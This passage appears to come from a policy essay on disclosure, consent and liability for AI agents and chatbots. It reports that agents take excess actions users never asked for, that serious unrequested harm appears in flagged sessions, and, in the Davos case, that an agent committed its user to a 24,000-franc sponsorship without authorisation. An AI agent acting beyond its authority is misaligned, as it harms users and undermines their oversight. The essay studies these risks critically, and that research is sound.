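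It is odd that they approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, when the first group approved 40%. Part of the difference is selection. Anyone who chose "never" got no prompt, which left the more permissive people to answer. But selection can't account for all of it. Suppose the 35 were exactly as willing as the first group to accept excess actions, so that they would have accepted 40.3% of the 245, or about 99. Even if every one of those had come up as a prompt, their approval rate would have been only

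99 ÷ 199 ≈ 50%.

Writing rules may have reassured people that they had already been careful, but Yan's data can't show whether it did. The groups were small, so some of the difference could be chance. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment, though leaving them out gave a similar result.

Participants reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A company that judged its prompts by asking users how much control they felt would not have noticed that one design let through many more unwanted actions.

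The four categories may have been too broad for anyone to commit to. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) designed prompts that offer narrower permissions, such as letting an agent email files from one folder to one recipient. The 16 people who tested them granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with these prompts as when the only lasting option covered everything a tool could do. This suggests that people will make some decisions in advance if the decisions are small enough, but it doesn't show whether they make them well.

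Yan proposes a similar system that detects repeated approvals and suggests a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues' interviews give reason for caution, because if users gave those approvals out of fatigue, they could easily confirm the rule for the same reason.

### From prompts to automated review

In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Largely because of that test, the company stopped showing prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve each action.

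Keeping people as a second check would have added very little in that test, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 2,000 is dangerous, and that a user spends three seconds on each request and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. That user would stop one dangerous action for every 14,700 prompts, which is about 12 hours of clicking. Those hours would be worth spending to keep an agent from wiping out a company's customer records, but not to prevent most of the mistakes agents could make.

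Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work. However, users chose how to run their sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

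Yan's third group, of 44 people, provides little evidence that people take prompts more seriously once the routine ones are gone. A model let 8 of the necessary actions through without asking and referred the other 10 actions to the participants, including all 7 excess ones. Although most of these prompts deserved a refusal, participants blocked only 53.9% of the excess actions, no better than the group that answered all 18 prompts. An 18-action day is too short to show whether fewer prompts would slow habituation over months.

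Automated review also takes decisions away from users, and Michael and Roesner object that users often can't see how the reviewer decides or adjust it to their own wishes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally check an agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems, but that advice depends on their reading more carefully than the testers did. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that asking users to approve plans is more promising, because a plan comes up once and describes the direction of the work in terms a user can judge.

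### Who is responsible after a click

Even if a user's approval does little to prevent harm, it may affect who is liable for it. The trade publication Reworked reports that current terms of service make users responsible for their agents' actions. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, a guide for merchants from the payments company Chargeflow, describes Visa rules from October 2026 that make cardholders responsible for what an agent's provider does. Users may well dispute this. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that people often delegate in imprecise terms, so a customer who regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. Asking for approval before every purchase would reduce the risk of such disputes but make the product less attractive.

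*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case the *New York Times* reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

A California law, Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the system acted autonomously, but it has no rule for dividing the blame among them. Yao suggests that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In the Davos case, the crucial question is whether anyone proposed the sponsorship to Heyneman as part of the plan. On that reasoning, approving a prompt that named the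 sum would have shifted much of the responsibility to him, but approving one that only asked whether to contact the organisers would not have.

Approval of one step is easy to mistake for approval of everything that follows. Anthropic's engineers found that their automated reviewer often identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it. A court reading the same record could make the same mistake.

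Existing law only partly covers purchases made by AI agents. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) says that Regulation E, the US rule on disputed electronic transfers, provides no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that the law on agents and principals could make the company providing the agent liable, but that a customer who later ratifies the action may take on responsibility. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* considers it unsettled whether a customer has received notice of a shop's terms when the agent accepts them by itself. Pinsent Masons warns that UK regulators may expect the customer, and not only the agent, to be aware of key terms such as cancellation rights.

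How much a user's approval counts should depend on whether the user could reasonably have seen the danger. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises smaller companies on using agents, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, formally responsible but powerless in practice. Anthropic's figures strengthen that argument. A developer who knows that 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command can foresee that many customers will do the same, and so has a weak case for claiming that its responsibility ended at the prompt. Users have a much weaker complaint if they read a plain statement of the consequences and still approved the action.

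When an agent's actions are reviewed automatically, the user may not have clicked to approve a particular action. The user has agreed at most to a general arrangement, and the provider's software has allowed the action, so it is harder to hold the user at fault except through the terms of service. A US bill that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyses would limit that use of the terms too, by imposing duties on agents, and in effect on their providers, that consumers could not waive.

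## Rules designed to produce an effect

Under most disclosure rules, a company complies by displaying the notice. If it earns more from confused users than from informed ones, it can display the notice and find other ways to keep them confused, as many websites did with cookie banners. Some reformers would hold the company responsible for what its users understand. Others would give the information to people better placed to use it, or regulate the product so that users don't have to read a notice.

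### Judging what customers understand

Environmental law often limits a factory's emissions and lets the owner decide how to meet the limit. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, the law professor Willis proposes regulating customers' confusion the same way. A firm could use any wording, video or product design it liked, but it would have to show that enough customers understood the main costs and risks they were taking on.

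In one example, at least 80% of the people paying a bank's overdraft fee would have to know about the fee and its amount when they decide on the purchase that triggers it. A bank that fell short might have to return some of the fees. A bank could meet the standard by explaining the fee better or making it simpler.

The closest precedent is in medicine. Before a US manufacturer can sell a prescription drug widely over the counter, it must offer the drug on trial in a few places, where researchers check whether buyers have the right symptoms and follow the label's directions. The US Food and Drug Administration has rejected drugs that 24% of buyers chose wrongly and accepted drugs with an error rate of 5%, but it has not explained these numbers. The precedent shows that such tests are feasible, but not that they would benefit customers elsewhere. It also has a gap, because manufacturers tend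 to drop warnings from their advertising after approval.

#### A worked test for a chatbot notice

Suppose a law requires shopping chatbots to make clear that the companies behind them earn a commission on what they recommend. Apart from Willis's 80%, the figures here are invented. A test could run as follows:

1. The regulator picks an accredited auditor at random, and the company pays. A company that chose its own auditor could favour lenient ones.
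2. The auditor draws customers at random from the company's full sales records until 400 have answered, and pays them for their time so that the sample isn't limited to the most interested.
3. Immediately after buying something the chatbot recommended, each customer answers one question: "Does the company that runs this chatbot get paid when you buy what it recommends?"
4. If fewer than 80% say yes, the company gives up part of its commissions since its last successful test. If it does much better, it can wait longer before the next one.
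5. The regulator interviews some customers itself to check the auditor's work.

With 400 answers, a result of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either side. A company whose true figure was exactly 80% would fail about half the time by chance. A regulator that wanted to be confident of compliance would have to require about 84%, or 336 correct answers. One that wanted to punish only clear failures would act below about 76%.

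Guessing is a bigger problem. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost 30% of the people who saw no AI label remembered one. The auditor should therefore put the same question to users of a similar chatbot that earns no commission and tells them nothing about commissions. If half of them say yes, a score of 80% means that the share of customers who really know is only

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

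The same kind of test would excuse most text chatbots from showing an AI-identity notice, because 98% of people in that experiment knew what they were talking to without one. A lifelike AI voice on the phone might well fail the test and have to identify itself more clearly. Companies would then focus on the products that people actually mistake for humans. But an 80% pass mark would allow up to a fifth of users to remain mistaken, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks every user has a right to know.

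Willis expects these rules to cost regulators more to enforce than ordinary disclosure rules. Small firms would have to test a larger share of their customers, so the regulator might have to pay for their tests or exempt them. Firms might also evade the rules, for instance by turning away the customers least likely to pass.

Starting with companies that have already deceived people would cost less. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the retailer Sears, which had disclosed the extent of its software's tracking on the 75th line of a scrolling text. The settlement specified how Sears must present the information in future, whereas Willis would have required the company to prove that users understood it.

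### Testing notices before requiring them

A regulator can also test a notice before making it compulsory. US regulators did this with a standard privacy notice for banks. Willis reports that just over 40% of participants could compare banks' data sharing, choose the bank that shared less and give an accurate reason. The test showed in advance that most people would not be able to make full use of the notice, even in a quiet laboratory.

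Notices that work in laboratory tests may not keep working once companies respond to them. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*, Willis warns that firms "will run circles around them when studies end and marketing begins". Testing notices before the law takes effect can rule out bad ones, but it can't show how companies will respond to the rest.

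Before the EU issued its AI icons, researchers tested various designs on people in several member states, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). All were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" beside the letters "AI" scored significantly higher on noticeability and clarity. The study also measured how authentic people thought the content was, which matters more for preventing deception, but the summary in the code doesn't give the result. The Commission promised to publish the full findings.

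Even the published result had limited influence on the code, which requires signatories to show the letters "AI" but only encourages them to add the word that made the icon clearer.

The code also sets an outcome for the label, which people should recognise immediately, without clicking on anything or paying sustained attention. A company can't meet this requirement just by using the official icon. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) reports the Commission as saying that the icon "does not establish legal compliance by itself". However, the code doesn't specify what share of viewers must recognise the label or require anyone to measure it.

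The code's signatories must test their machine-readable marks and detectors before putting an AI system on the market, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Visible labels could be tested in a similar way, by asking viewers whether "AI-generated" means that a story is false. Under the code, the label is meant to describe only a post's origin, but participants in several experiments treated it as a sign of falsehood. In its written contribution on labelling, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, called user testing before deployment essential.

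The EU's AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission. Since the code came out on 10 June 2026, the first review is due by June 2028. That review will be much more informative if platforms start randomly varying their labels now and record the results.

### Information at the point of decision

The policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that transparency works best when the information becomes part of a decision people already make. For example, diners see a restaurant's hygiene card at the door, when they are deciding whether to eat there.

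Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested something similar for people choosing an AI system. They gave 330 participants 30 small decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, and paid them for each correct answer. For each one, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was useful but incomplete, because a third of the bad systems scored as highly as the good ones.

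The table shows how much the score could have helped and how much it did help. The second and third columns follow from the experiment's design.

| Bad systems among the ten | Chance of picking a bad one blindly | Chance after avoiding all low scores | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

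The scores changed which AI systems people used but didn't significantly change how often they used AI. A regulator who looked only at overall use would have concluded that the disclosure had failed. The scores helped least in the worst market, where even someone who avoided every low score would usually have ended up with a bad system.

Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten than people who saw only names. They delegated only 57.7% of the decisions, though few could have expected to match the good system's 90% accuracy. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust kept them from delegating more.

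The researchers made sure the scores were accurate, but a real company can advertise the benchmark on which its product does best, and many developers filled in their app-store privacy labels wrongly. Participants also made 30 choices in a row and learned immediately whether each answer was right, which rarely happens with financial or medical advice.

Many AI disclosures appear when users aren't making a decision, such as when they come across a labelled video in a feed. AlgoSoc argues that if labels are meant to empower people, they should come with options for control. A button for seeing fewer AI-generated posts would at least let viewers act on the information.

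### Writing for intermediaries

Few users have the time or skill to check a company's claims, but one researcher can check them on behalf of millions. Kollnig and colleagues found iPhone apps that fingerprinted users who had refused tracking, and outside auditors measured how many deepfakes platforms left unlabelled. Disclosures written for researchers and auditors can be long and technical, because these readers know what to look for. Software can also act for users, as when a browser sends a privacy signal to websites.

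The EU code's rules on machine-readable marks are designed to produce an effect. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers free and unlimited use of their detectors. The code also encourages signatories that publish deepfakes to let outsiders report missing labels, and requires them to review well-supported reports.

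Intermediaries help only if they have the right data and somebody acts on what they find. The EU's database of moderation decisions, for example, doesn't show how much AI-generated content the platforms label. Companies could report a few specific figures, such as how many users opt out of training or leave a companion chatbot after a reminder. Regulators could use these figures to judge rules that outsiders currently can't evaluate. People who have to decide now would still need a plain notice, since a researcher's findings may come out months later.

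### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses, sometimes for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked some students to estimate the value of coins in six jars and paid them for accuracy. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the estimators.

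Cain reports in a dissertation that the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they, like the estimators, earned the most from accurate estimates. When advisers earned more from high estimates and the estimators didn't know this, they suggested an average of $20.16. When a note in large type disclosed the conflict of interest to estimators, the average rose to $24.16.

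The estimators seem to have discounted the advice more after reading the note, but not by enough. The gap between the advice and their own estimates grew by about $2.50, which could be chance, while the advice rose by $4. Individual estimates were further from the truth, with the average error rising from $5.14 to $6.69. The average of all their estimates was almost exactly right, at $18.14, because people tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out across the group.

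Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been fairly warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

#### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The earlier experiment had only 147 participants, and its advisers couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure with a different guessing task, then let a new group of advisers choose how to be paid. Without disclosure, 63% chose the option that rewarded them for misleading people, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The share of people who then gave a correct estimate rose from 14% to 35%, because more of them had an adviser who wasn't paid to mislead them.

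Sah directly replicated a later study by Cain's team, on house prices, and again found that disclosure led to more biased advice. There was little or no sign that disclosure changed the recipients' accuracy, but combining both studies showed that they ended up with less money.

The effect also depends on advisers' professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are generally sceptical of favourable laboratory results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

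Someone who distrusts advice may still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments showing that disclosing an adviser's reward could lower trust yet increase the pressure to comply, if people felt obliged to help the adviser earn that reward. People may feel less obliged to a chatbot, although users of AI companions have reported feeling guilty about leaving.

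These experiments studied human advisers, so applying them to AI companies is speculative. But they suggest that a company required to disclose its chatbot's intent might make the chatbot pushier to recover lost sales. Tests on users miss this risk. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, for example, the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure. Disclosure is more likely to help if the company can easily give up the practice it must disclose. A shop could drop a hidden commission more easily than a company could drop the advertising that funds its free chatbot.

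### Rules that need no reader

If a company can't or won't remove the conflict, a legislator can restrict the conduct directly. Willis recommends this kind of rule when customers don't want to decide for themselves, or when getting them to understand would cost more than it is worth.

A rule can focus on results. One US regulation made for-profit colleges' access to federal student loans depend on whether former students could repay their debts, so applicants didn't have to work out from a brochure whether a course was worth the price. A court struck down part of the regulation but accepted the general idea of judging colleges by their results. A regulator could similarly limit how often an AI agent causes serious harm that its user didn't ask for. This is plausible because Anthropic has measured such harm in sessions that its safety systems flagged, but companies would need a common definition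 of harm.

A protective default, like Apple's on tracking, is less restrictive and still protects people who never read the prompt. But companies can wear users down or confuse them into giving up the protection. Ayres and Schwartz, who proposed the warning box for unexpected contract terms, would let customers opt out of rules that require firms to prove that customers understand. Willis objects that firms would probably find it easy to confuse them into opting out.

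Substantive rules can also have bigger drawbacks than the notices they replace. Apple's default reduced app publishers' advertising revenue, and a ban on an AI feature would take it away from people who use it sensibly. A useless notice wastes a few seconds of many people's time and gives the false impression that the problem has been dealt with, but these drawbacks are harder to see.

In the United States, companies can argue that a compulsory notice violates their freedom of speech. Courts are generally more willing to uphold compulsory statements of uncontroversial fact than of opinion, so "AI-generated" is easier to defend than a harm label such as "misleading". Willis's approach lets the company choose the wording, but the company may still have to tell customers something it would rather not. Restricting what a companion chatbot may say to adults could raise a harder free-speech question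 than requiring a notice above the chat.

Some object that such rules are paternalistic because adults should be free to make choices a regulator dislikes. Willis takes this objection seriously and argues that the law shouldn't decide whether a honeymoon is a good reason for a payday loan. But people often don't want to study every product they use, and a rule that makes them do so also overrides their wishes. A default that users can change with one deliberate choice accommodates both those who want to decide for themselves and those who don't, provided the company can't keep asking users to change it until they give in. An outright ban needs a stronger justification, such as serious harm to children or to other people who never agreed to the risk.
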